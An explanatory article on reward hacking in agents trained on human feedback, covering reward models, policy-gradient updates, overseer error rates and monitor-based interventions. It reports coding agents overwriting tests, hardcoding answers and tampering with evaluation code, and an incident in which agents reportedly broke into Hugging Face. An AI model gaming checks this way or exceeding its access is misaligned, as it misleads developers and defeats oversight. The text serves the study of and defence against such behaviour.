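# Reward hacking in agents trained on human feedback: when the overseer's judgement removes the incentive

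## How an agent is trained on human judgements

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of an AI system's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely. RLHF suits tasks that nobody can specify in a formula but that most people can judge when they see the result, and companies have used it to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Reward hacking is a failure in which the system learns behaviour that scores well but defeats the purpose of the people who set up the score. It can occur whenever training uses a score. Human judgement seems to offer a remedy, because a person who recognises a hack can prefer honest work to it. A hack that loses every comparison should go unrewarded, so the system should not learn it. How well this works depends on how training turns judgements into changes in the system.

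### Policy, trajectory and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step it observes the current situation, called the state, and takes an action. The rule it uses to choose actions is called the policy. In modern systems the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training changes the network. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A coding agent, for example, is a language model with access to files and a command line. Its state includes the request, the files it has opened and the output of earlier commands. An action is the next command or edit, and the trajectory is the transcript of the whole session.

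Reward is a number that the training procedure assigns to a step or to a whole trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over the trajectories it produces. A typical algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts the network to make actions more probable if they led to more reward than usual and less probable if they led to less.

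This procedure does not require the agent to want reward, or even to represent it. Training creates an incentive for a behaviour if the procedure reinforces that behaviour. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two senses of "incentive", the direction in which a single update pushes the policy and the policy to which repeated updates converge.

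### The training loop

In a video game the reward can simply be the score. For a robot that should do a backflip, or an assistant that should give a useful answer, no such number exists. A person could in principle score every step, but reinforcement learning can run through hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by adding a second neural network, the reward model. It learns from human comparisons to predict which behaviour the person would prefer, and its output serves as the reward. Earlier researchers had tried the idea on small problems; this paper scaled it up to deep neural networks, and the current method descends from it. The person, group or assisted evaluator who does the judging is the overseer. The loop has five steps:

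1. The policy acts and produces trajectories.
2. The overseer looks at two of them, or at a clip from each, and says which is better.
3. An ordinary supervised-learning procedure fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward model's output.
5. The changed policy produces new trajectories, which supply the next round of comparisons.

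Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and the average comparison took contractors three to five seconds, so a task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

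The fifth step matters because a reward model fitted only once, to the clumsy behaviour of an early policy, has to extrapolate to everything the policy does later. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's weak points.

With language models the overseer usually compares two complete answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each answer a single number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the subject, state the standard training objective as

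$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the reward model. The second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a fixed reference model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. A high β keeps the policy close to behaviour that the reward model is likely to score sensibly, but slows improvement.

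### From comparisons to scores

A comparison yields only an order, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge between them is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each trajectory has a score, and that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

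Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that the overseer will choose A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

Fitting works in the other direction, from recorded choices to scores. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model had assigned to it. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the overseer picks A and 1.31 if the overseer picks B. Fitting adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. If overseers choose trajectories like A over trajectories like B 73 times in 100, the total is lowest when the scores differ by about 1. The difference between two scores therefore reflects how often overseers prefer one kind of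 behaviour to another, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings reflects how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

### Trajectories, actions and outcomes

An overseer who compares whole trajectories judges each attempt from beginning to end, including how the agent carried it out. The reward then applies to the whole attempt, so the learning algorithm has to divide the credit among the steps.

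The overseer can instead rate single actions. Uesato and colleagues use "approval" to mean a rating of one action in one state that takes into account the consequences the overseer expects. For example, a coding agent that runs the test suite before it changes anything has repaired nothing yet, so a reward for immediate progress would be zero. An overseer who expects the test output to reveal the fault would still rate the action highly. Because the rating already accounts for expected consequences, training can optimise each action on its own rating and ignore later rewards. This is called myopic optimisation, and it amounts to setting γ to 0. It requires more of the overseer, who has to foresee where an action leads, and the theoretical results of Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer can do so accurately.

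In much agent training, the reward comes from a program rather than from a judgement of behaviour. The program checks a measurable outcome, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or whether software passes a set of tests. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, reports in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that the vast majority of agent training relies on verifiers that use test suites to decide whether a task is complete. These verifiers are attractive because they cost less than expert review. The team considers expert review harder to game and better at capturing what the user wants, but nobody can supply it at the scale that training requires.

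### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes a program fail its tests. The agent can fix the bug, report that it couldn't, or overwrite the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. The reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail.

| What the agent does | Tests at the end | Reward for passing tests | Rank given by an overseer who reads the transcript |
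|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | Pass | 1 | First |
| Reports that it could not | Fail | 0 | Second |
| Overwrites the tests | Pass | 1 | Third |

Repairing the bug and overwriting the test file receive the same reward, so a learning algorithm that gets only this reward cannot distinguish them, however long it runs. The result is worse on a bug the policy cannot fix, because an honest report receives 0 and an overwrite receives 1, so training reinforces the overwrite. A person who reads the transcript can see the command that changed the test file and rank the overwrite last.

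Developers can block the crudest version by hiding the tests or restoring the originals before the final run, but agents can still reach the same end state in other ways. The Qwen Team reviewed trajectories from environments that engineers had already hardened against several known shortcuts. Agents tampered with the tests in 3.69% of attempts and with the surrounding evaluation code in 8.25%, and these attempts passed less often than the average of about 60%. Tampering may be more common on hard tasks, so the lower pass rate does not prove that it hurt. Agents retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72% of those passed. A copied patch and an original one can leave the repository in an identical state, in which case only the record of the agent's actions shows which it was.

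The team then used an automated monitor to read the trajectories during training and penalise those with suspicious access to information. Averaged over three benchmarks, the monitor reduced the share of attempts that passed the tests by a flagged shortcut from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without a flag rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures count only the hacks that the monitor recognises, so an unfamiliar hack would be counted as clean work.

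Agents face the same choice outside training. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight frontier models nine programming problems with faulty tests or checkers. The agents hacked in 85 of 360 runs (23.6%), hardcoding answers in 50 and editing the test files in 35. On problems with sound checkers, the rate was close to zero. When Gomez added a tool for reporting defects and a written policy against hacking, the rate fell to 5.3%. The baseline overstates the rate for models in general, because Gomez left out six other models that had not reached 8% in a screening round. The study still suggests that agents will make the honest report in the middle row of the table when they are given a way to do so.

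### Reward hacking, failure and tampering

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an early description of the problem, in which an objective has an easy solution that satisfies it literally but perverts the designer's intent. In its example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. A hack is behaviour that would earn high reward under some measure of the task while defeating the designer's purpose. The behaviour need not actually be rewarded, so overwriting the tests is still a hack in a training run where nobody rewards passing them. An honest alternative is any behaviour available to the agent in the same situation that is not a hack, including openly reporting failure.

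Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the reward used in training and J₂ its value under the reward the designer really means. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Suppose both policies can repair half of all bugs; on the rest, π reports failure and π′ overwrites the tests. The test reward gives π a value of 0.5 and π′ a value of 1. If the designer counts a repair as 1, a report as 0 and an overwritten suite as −1, the true values are 0.5 and 0, so the order reverses. Ruling out every such reversal is a strict requirement. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that choose actions probabilistically, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank policies identically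 or one gives every policy the same value. A pair counts as hackable if any reversal exists, whether or not training would find it.

Reward hacking differs from ordinary failure, in which the agent attempts the task, falls short, and receives a score that reflects the shortfall. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, counts an empty submission as a failure of capability, time or format, not as hacking. It also doesn't count a false claim that the tests passed as hacking, which makes more sense when tests determine the reward than when a human reader does. A policy can also fail to learn what a correct reward favours, for instance because it explored too little. Jan Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

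A wrong patch that passes because the tests are too weak to catch it falls between failure and hacking. Gomez avoids this difficulty by counting acts, so editing a test file is a hack even if the submitted program is correct. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, uses the gap between an agent's pass rate on tests it can see and its pass rate on held-out ones. That gap includes agents that memorise the visible tests in a lookup table, and also agents that build each feature separately and never get the features to work together. Weaker models show larger gaps, so the benchmark probably measures lack of skill in part.

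Tampering means changing the feedback, or the process that produces it, instead of doing the task. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), use the term only for improper influence on the reward process, not for gaming a reward function. Leike and colleagues make the same distinction because the remedies may differ. Gaming may require a more accurate reward model, while tampering may require better protection of the software, hardware and feedback. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary somewhat imprecise.

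In the coding example, whether overwriting the tests is tampering or a hack depends on the source of the reward. If the agent is rewarded for passing the tests, they are part of the process that produces the reward, so overwriting them is tampering. If the reward comes from an overseer who reads the transcript, the test files are part of the material the agent works on, so overwriting them is a hack that the overseer can see and rank. Tampering would then mean altering the recorded judgement or influencing the overseer.

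## Why training does not reinforce a hack ranked below honest work

Paul Christiano suggested in 2014 that an agent could choose its actions by a person's ratings instead of pursuing a goal. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on Arbital, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human overseer called Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Such an agent would overwrite a developer's tests only if it expected Hugh to rate that above every alternative, which Hugh would not do if he understood the action.

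An approval-directed chess player makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best moves, so its play is limited by Hugh's ability as well as its own. But Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent's work becomes careless too, but the agent does not aggressively pursue a distorted version of what Hugh wants. Christiano still thought ratings could be exploited, because an agent that maximises approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he does not understand them.

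A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not follow Arthur's procedure. The network outputs probabilities and does not have to estimate Hugh's opinion, so for a trained agent the argument has to be about the training procedure. In 2014 Christiano doubted that a search that judged agents only by their behaviour could produce an approval-directed one, partly because an agent that maximises reported approval in test cases might not do so elsewhere. He later withdrew that conclusion.

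### The argument

It has three premises:

1. Each update pushes a behaviour up if its rating is above the average for what the policy currently does, and down if its rating is below that average.
2. In every situation, the overseer rates each hack below the honest alternatives that the agent can produce there.
3. The updates depend on the overseer's ratings and on nothing else.

Training therefore favours honest work over the hack, and a policy that keeps improving under these ratings ends up honest. Premise 1 is a mathematical fact about a simple kind of policy, but premises 2 and 3 are claims about a particular overseer and a particular training run, and either can be false.

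Uesato and colleagues define δ(*s*, *a*) as the overseer's approval of action *a* in state *s*, which is higher for actions the overseer prefers in that state. They call a policy approval-optimal if no other policy has higher expected approval in any state. Such a policy always takes the top-rated action, or randomizes among actions tied for the top. If every top-rated action is honest in every state, an approval-optimal policy never hacks.

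A learning algorithm has aligned convergence incentives if the policies it produces converge, with probability 1, to an approval-optimal policy. It has aligned update incentives if, in every state and at every stage of training, the average update does not lower the policy's expected approval. Because expected approval is an average over everything the policy might do, an update can raise it and still make one particular hack more common.

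### What one update does

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, work through the simplest case, in which the agent faces one situation, makes one choice and receives one reward. The policy has one adjustable number for each behaviour, its logit θ(*a*), and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

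Let *r*(*a*) be the rating of behaviour *a*, and let r̄ be the policy's average rating, the sum of π(*b*)*r*(*b*) over all behaviours. A small increase in θ(*a*) raises π(*a*) at the rate π(*a*)(1 − π(*a*)), and lowers every other π(*b*) at the rate π(*a*)π(*b*). The effect on the average rating is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\bigl(1-\pi(a)\bigr)r(a) - \sum_{b \neq a}\pi(a)\pi(b)r(b) = \pi(a)\bigl(r(a)-\bar r\bigr)$$

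A policy-gradient step changes each behaviour's logit by the learning rate times the behaviour's probability times the gap between its rating and the average rating. Adding 100 to every rating does not change the step, because the average also rises by 100. This suits ratings fitted to comparisons, because comparisons determine only the differences between ratings.

Suppose the coding agent currently repairs the program in 20% of attempts, reports failure in 50% and overwrites the tests in 30%. An overseer who reads the transcript rates these behaviours 1, 0 and −1, for an average of −0.1. A reward for passing the tests gives them 1, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5.

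| Behaviour | Probability | Overseer's rating | Update | Test reward | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 0.2 | 1 | +0.22 | 1 | +0.10 |
| Reports failure | 0.5 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Overwrites the tests | 0.3 | −1 | −0.27 | 1 | +0.15 |

Under the overseer's ratings, the push on the overwrite is 0.3 × (−1 + 0.1) = −0.27. With a learning rate of 1, a single update cuts the overwrite's probability from 30% to about 23%. The test reward raises it to about 36%, and its strongest negative push is on reporting failure. Under the overseer's ratings, reporting failure gets a small positive push because frequent overwrites keep the average rating below zero. Once repairs become common, the average rises above zero and that push turns negative.

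The lowest-rated behaviour can never be above average, so its logit never rises, but its probability can still rise for a while. Suppose the agent repairs in 10% of attempts, reports failure in 89% and overwrites in 1%, with the overseer's ratings unchanged. The update to the overwrite's logit is about −0.01, while the update to the report's is −0.08. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the probability lost by the report goes to the other two behaviours, and overwriting climbs from 1% to about 1.05%. Overwriting still becomes less likely relative to repair, which has the highest rating and eventually becomes dominant. When there are several hacks, a mild one can also become more likely, because its rating can be above average while the policy mostly commits worse ones.

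### Where repeated updates lead

Mei and colleagues prove that, in this one-situation case, repeated updates from any starting point raise the policy's average rating towards that of the top-rated behaviour. The shortfall after *t* updates is at most a constant divided by *t*. The constant can be very large because it depends on how small the probability of the top-rated behaviour becomes during training.

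One of their examples has three actions with ratings of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% is already close to the best action after 100 updates. If it starts with 1%, 5% and 94% instead, it first moves towards the action rated 0.9 and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. If that action were a hack and the action rated 1.0 an honest repair, the theorem would still guarantee an honest policy eventually. But a training run of ordinary length might stop while the agent was hacking nearly all the time, so a hack ranked second is much riskier than one ranked last.

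These results assume that each update uses the exact average over all behaviours, but real training estimates that average from a few sampled attempts. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence proof to sampled updates with any constant learning rate. The standard method still converges with sampling because its steps shrink as the policy approaches certainty, which leaves other actions some chance of being tried. Some faster variants, including natural policy gradient, lack this property and can settle permanently on a worse action.

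A bigger simplification is that each behaviour has its own logit. A neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so an update that makes an agent readier to edit files might make it likelier both to repair programs and to overwrite tests. The guarantee fails even in a much simpler setting. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example with a single choice, where the logits are linear functions of shared parameters and the method can miss the best action. Uesato and colleagues do not claim convergence for practical networks. For large models, the derivation shows the direction in which ratings push the policy, but experiments are needed to find out whether it reaches the highest-rated behaviour.

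### Honest alternatives within the agent's reach

It is tempting to put premise 2 more simply, as a requirement that the overseer never prefer a hack to a proper solution. That is too weak. Consider an overseer who dislikes admissions of failure and gives ratings of 1 to a repair, −1 to a report of failure and 0 to an overwrite. This overseer never prefers the hack to a repair. With the probabilities used before, the average rating is −0.3, and the updates are

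- +0.26 for repairing the program,
- −0.35 for reporting failure,
- +0.09 for overwriting the tests.

With a learning rate of 1, the overwrite's probability rises from 30% to about 35%. The policy's average rating also rises, from −0.3 to about −0.1, so the update meets the definition of an aligned update incentive even though it reinforces the hack.

If the agent can repair the bug, the rise is temporary, because repairs eventually take over. If it cannot, only the report and the overwrite remain. If their proportions stay the same, the agent reports failure in 62.5% of attempts and overwrites in 37.5%. The update is then −0.23 for the report and +0.23 for the overwrite, and overwriting is the approval-optimal policy. If the overseer instead rates the report 0 and the overwrite −1, the updates are the same size but have opposite signs. The hack therefore has to rank below an honest action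 available to the agent in that situation, which on an impossible task is usually reporting failure.

According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), impossible tasks contributed to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' environment lacked files that the task required, the automatic verifier apparently could not detect that the task was impossible, and the agents had no way to object, so hacking was the only way to obtain the reward.

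The essay proposes a right of appeal. An agent that thinks a task is impossible would submit evidence, such as proof that a file is missing, and its estimated probability that the appeal will succeed. A separate verifier would check the evidence and pass hard cases to more capable verifiers, with a human at the end of the chain. If the task turned out to be impossible, the trainers would reset the episode.

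An agent might also appeal against tasks that are merely difficult. To discourage this, the essay proposes rewarding calibration, for instance by penalising the squared difference between the agent's estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If an appeal has a 30% chance of success, an agent that claims 90% has an expected penalty of 0.57, while one that reports 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21. The trainers would also include tasks they knew to be impossible, and penalise agents that failed to appeal.

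The proposal is speculative, and the essay reports no trial of it, although Gomez's reporting tool did reduce hacking outside training. Allowing appeals also doesn't by itself change the reward for a hack. If the verifier still gives full marks when the agent overwrites the test suite, the agent may score higher by overwriting than by appealing. The overseer has to both offer an honest alternative and rate it above the hack.

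The overseer can also rate an honest report too highly. If a report and a repair both get 1 and the overwrite gets −1, the updates in the original example are +0.12 for repairing, +0.30 for reporting failure and −0.42 for overwriting. Training removes the hack but teaches the agent to give up on bugs it could have fixed. Ranking repair first, report second and hack last avoids both outcomes.

### Ties and averages

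If every behaviour gets the same rating, each rating equals the average and every expected update is zero. So if an overseer cannot distinguish an overwrite from a repair, and the agent does nothing else, training does not make either more likely on average. The policy tends to keep hacking at the rate it started with, apart from random drift due to sampling.

A third behaviour with a lower rating changes this. Both tied behaviours then get positive updates, but each update is proportional to the behaviour's probability, so the more common one gains more. In the table, the test reward gives repairs and overwrites the same score, but the overwrite's update is +0.15 and the repair's is +0.10 because the policy was already overwriting more often. When several behaviours tie for the top, the convergence result of Mei and colleagues covers only their combined probability. The proof in *Small steps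 no more* excludes ties and leaves them as an open problem.

An overseer who never prefers a hack to honest work might still fail to remove it, because they might be indifferent between the two. Premise 2 therefore requires the overseer to rate the hack strictly lower.

Training also averages ratings over all the occasions on which the agent makes a choice. If a hack is rated below the honest alternative on every occasion, its average is lower too, whatever the size of the gaps between ratings. If the order varies between occasions, the size of the gaps matters. The Arbital essay illustrates this with a bridge that, as far as Arthur can tell, has a 1% chance of collapsing. Hugh knows whether it will hold, and gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −200 for driving onto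 a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for stopping at one that would have held, the expected rating for driving falls to about −1, and Arthur stops. Hugh prefers the same action in each case under both sets of ratings. An overseer who records only which behaviour was better, and not by how much, can therefore encourage an agent to risk a rare disaster.

### The theorem on unhackable rewards

The argument seems to conflict with a theorem of Skalse and colleagues, who proved that two non-constant rewards are hackable over the set of all probabilistic policies unless they rank those policies in the same order. No human overseer's ratings will match the designer's real values that closely, so the ratings will be hackable.

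The one-situation case shows why the condition is so strict. In that case, a policy's value is the average of its behaviours' values, weighted by their probabilities. With three behaviours, the possible policies form a triangle, and policies of equal value lie along parallel lines across it. If the overseer's lines run at a different angle from the designer's, any policy inside the triangle can be changed in a direction that raises one value and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the general version, that such a direction at any point guarantees a reversed pair nearby. The lines have the same angle only if the two sets of ratings differ by no more than an added constant and a change of scale. The overseer would have to rank the behaviours correctly and also get the relative sizes of the gaps between them exactly right.

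Here is a case in which the order is right but the overseer rates one behaviour too low:

| Behaviour | Designer's value | Overseer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 1 | 1 |
| Reports failure with a diagnosis | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Reports failure without one | 0 | 0 |
| Overwrites the tests | −1 | −1 |

A policy that always reports failure with a diagnosis is worth 0.7 to the designer and 0.4 to the overseer. A policy that repairs half the time and otherwise reports failure without a diagnosis is worth 0.5 to both. The designer prefers the first policy and the overseer prefers the second, so the pair of rewards is hackable, but neither policy alters the tests. Training on the overseer's ratings teaches the agent to repair when it can and to report failure with a diagnosis when it can't, as training on the designer's values would.

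Other reversals do involve the hack. A policy that repairs in 75% of attempts and overwrites in 25% is also worth 0.5 to both the overseer and the designer. The overseer ranks it above a policy that always gives a diagnosis, while the designer ranks it below. Training would not stop at this policy, because the overwrite's rating is 1.5 below the average. The overwrite's update is therefore −0.375, and the repair's is +0.375.

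The same reversal would do harm if the agent could not learn the two behaviours separately. Suppose shared parameters allowed training only to shift probability between always giving a diagnosis and this fixed mixture of repairs and overwrites. The overseer's ratings would then favour the mixture, and training would converge to a policy that overwrites the tests a quarter of the time, even though the overseer had ranked every individual behaviour correctly.

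Whether a pair of rewards is hackable thus depends on which policies are available. If the agent must choose one behaviour outright, both columns of the table rank the four possible policies in the same order, so the pair is not hackable. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, and any reward, some other reward ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their result, that the policies must not all lie on a single line, as they do when training can only trade one mixture for another. Along a line, two non-constant rewards must either agree completely or oppose each other completely. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the original theorem, since each set still contains a continuous range of policies.

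Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it covers policies with low measured reward and high true value, even though training would be unlikely to find them. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a 2024 definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to the concern here. The training reward must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. The original three behaviours, repairing, reporting failure and overwriting, have true values of 1, 0 and −1, so a reference policy that repairs in 40% of attempts, reports failure in 55% and overwrites in 5% has a true value of 0.35. The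 policy that maximises the overseer's ratings always repairs and has a true value of 1, so these ratings are not hackable in this sense. The test reward also correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but one of the policies that maximise it always overwrites and has a true value of −1.

### What has to be true in practice

Premise 2 has to cover every hack that training might discover, and that set grows as agents become more capable and their tasks longer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* argues more generally that no one can specify the right reward for every possible behaviour, so a sufficiently powerful search will eventually find behaviour that is rewarded incorrectly. The argument still holds if the ratings are right wherever training goes, but this objection is a reason to doubt that they will stay right indefinitely. In the essay's view, present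 systems are far from that limit. It argues that in the Hugging Face case even a language model would have recognised the break-in as wrong if asked, but this information did not reach the verifier or the update.

Premises 2 and 3 therefore contain a number of more specific conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold:

1. In each situation the agent can produce an honest alternative, and training samples it often enough to reinforce it.
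2. The overseer's mistakes are not so frequent or so systematic that some hack has a higher average rating than the honest alternative.
3. If a reward model replaces the overseer, its scores preserve the overseer's order, even for behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons.
4. The overseer sees what the agent did, and not just the agent's account of it.
5. The overseer knows enough to recognise a hack on seeing one.
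6. The agent cannot raise its rating by altering the feedback or influencing the overseer. Decoupled approval, which trains on ratings of actions sampled independently of the ones the agent takes, is an attempt to remove the incentive to do so.
7. Reward that arrives later does not reinforce an early step of a hack when the overseer would have rated that step poorly.
8. No other reward or earlier training pushes the policy towards the hack, and reinforcing an honest behaviour does not strengthen a hack along with it.

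## How often the overseer can be wrong before hacking pays

Premise 2 requires the overseer to rate every hack below honest work, but no overseer always does. Occasional mistakes may not matter, because training responds to a behaviour's average rating. How many hacks the overseer can miss before hacking becomes worthwhile depends on the reward for a missed hack, the penalty for a detected one, and how often the agent could succeed honestly.

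### The break-even miss rate

Suppose the overseer gives *V* to work that looks like a genuine success and 0 to an honest failure. A detected hack costs the agent *L*. The overseer misses a hack with probability *m*, and then rewards it like a success. An honest attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The average reward is *mV* − (1 − *m*)*L* for hacking and *pV* for trying honestly, so hacking pays when

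$$mV - (1-m)L > pV, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad m > \frac{pV+L}{V+L}$$

Suppose *V* = 1 and the agent repairs a bug once in 20 attempts (*p* = 0.05). If a detected hack brings neither reward nor penalty (*L* = 0), hacking has a higher expected reward than attempting the repair once the overseer misses more than 5% of hacks. A penalty of 1 for a detected hack raises that threshold to 52.5%.

The threshold also equals *p* + (1 − *p*) × *L*/(*V* + *L*). With no penalty it is simply *p*, and a penalty equal to *V* moves it halfway from *p* to 1. With *V* = 1, the thresholds are:

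| Chance of honest success | No penalty | *L* = 1 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

Rewarding an honest report of failure also raises the threshold. If such a report earns *r*, an agent that tries the task and reports any failure earns *pV* + (1 − *p*)*r* on average. With *V* = 1, *r* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.05, that is 0.335, so the overseer can miss about a third of hacks before hacking earns more, even with no penalty for those it catches. Trying first still earns more than giving up at once, provided *r* is less than *V*.

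### False accusations

An overseer may also mistake honest work for a hack. Suppose this happens to a fraction *f* of honest attempts, successful or not, and each accusation costs *L*. An honest attempt is now worth (1 − *f*)*pV* − *fL*, and hacking pays when

$$m > (1-f)\,\frac{pV+L}{V+L}$$

False accusations therefore lower the threshold in proportion. In the example, it falls from 52.5% to about 47% if the overseer accuses 10% of honest attempts, and to about 26% if the overseer accuses half of them.

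False accusations also limit how heavy the penalty can be. With *p* = 0.05, *f* = 0.1 and *L* = 1, an honest attempt is worth 0.045 − 0.1 = −0.055. An agent that submits nothing cannot be accused and earns 0, so training would discourage honest attempts as well as hacks. An honest attempt is worth more than submitting nothing only if *L* is below (1 − *f*)*pV*/*f*, which is 0.45 here. With a penalty that small, the overseer can miss at most 31% of hacks before hacking becomes the better option.

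### Why hard tasks are the dangerous ones

Overwriting the tests is no harder when the bug is harder to fix. A missed hack earns *V* however hard the task is, while the value of an honest attempt falls as *p* falls. An overseer with a fixed miss rate can therefore deter hacking on easy tasks and encourage it on hard ones.

Some theoretical work on noisy rewards seems to allow far more error. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a policy that produces right and wrong solutions and a grader that makes mistakes at fixed rates. They found that wrong solutions die out whenever the grader accepts them less often than right ones, and that errors short of this limit only slow learning. A grader that accepts 40% of wrong solutions and 60% of right ones would still be good enough. In experiments on Python problems with artificial grading errors, training improved the model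 up to the predicted limit and made it worse beyond that.

The result agrees with the formula above when *p* = 1. Hacking then pays only if *m* exceeds 1 − *f*, that is, if the overseer accepts hacks more often than correct work. But an agent facing a hard bug can't guarantee a correct repair. If its attempts rarely succeed, a hack can earn more on average even if the overseer would accept every correct repair.

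In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the effect of difficulty. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on LeetCode programming problems for 400 steps and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. An answer earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, but a loophole let the model replace the tests with its own. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if correct answers became very rare.

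When no evaluator checked for hacks, every run on the standard problems ended in hacking. The model had initially solved 20% of those problems. On an easier set, of which it initially solved 49%, 60% of runs ended in hacking, and hacking took about 70 steps longer to appear. Extending the easier runs to 800 steps changed little, so easier problems made hacking less common as well as later.

The break-even formula does not predict this difference. If nobody checks, *m* is 1, and hacking earns more reward on average than an honest attempt at any success rate below 100%. But this advantage is smaller on easier problems, so training reinforces each hack less strongly. Wong and colleagues suggest that the more frequent rewards for correct answers also make the policy more stable.

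The formula does apply when an evaluator penalises hacks. Wong and colleagues simulated evaluators of known accuracy by taking the correct label for each answer, hack or not, and flipping some labels at random. An answer labelled as a hack lost 3, but kept whatever the tests had paid. At 90% accuracy, the expected rewards were:

- hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

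The 0.35 is roughly the share of problems the model could solve by the time hacking usually increased sharply. At the initial share of 20%, trying would also have been worth 0.8, so an evaluator with 90% accuracy would have given the model no reason to prefer trying to hacking.

### Why an average error rate misleads

The calculation so far assumes that every hack has the same chance of escaping detection. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, separates random errors, which fit this assumption, from systematic errors, which do not. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the work is right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the response. The review points out that a policy can learn to produce or avoid such a property, but cannot learn to trigger a random error.

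Random grading errors narrow the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers without reversing it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that the gap shrinks by a constant factor. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a right one 0.8, instead of 0 and 1.

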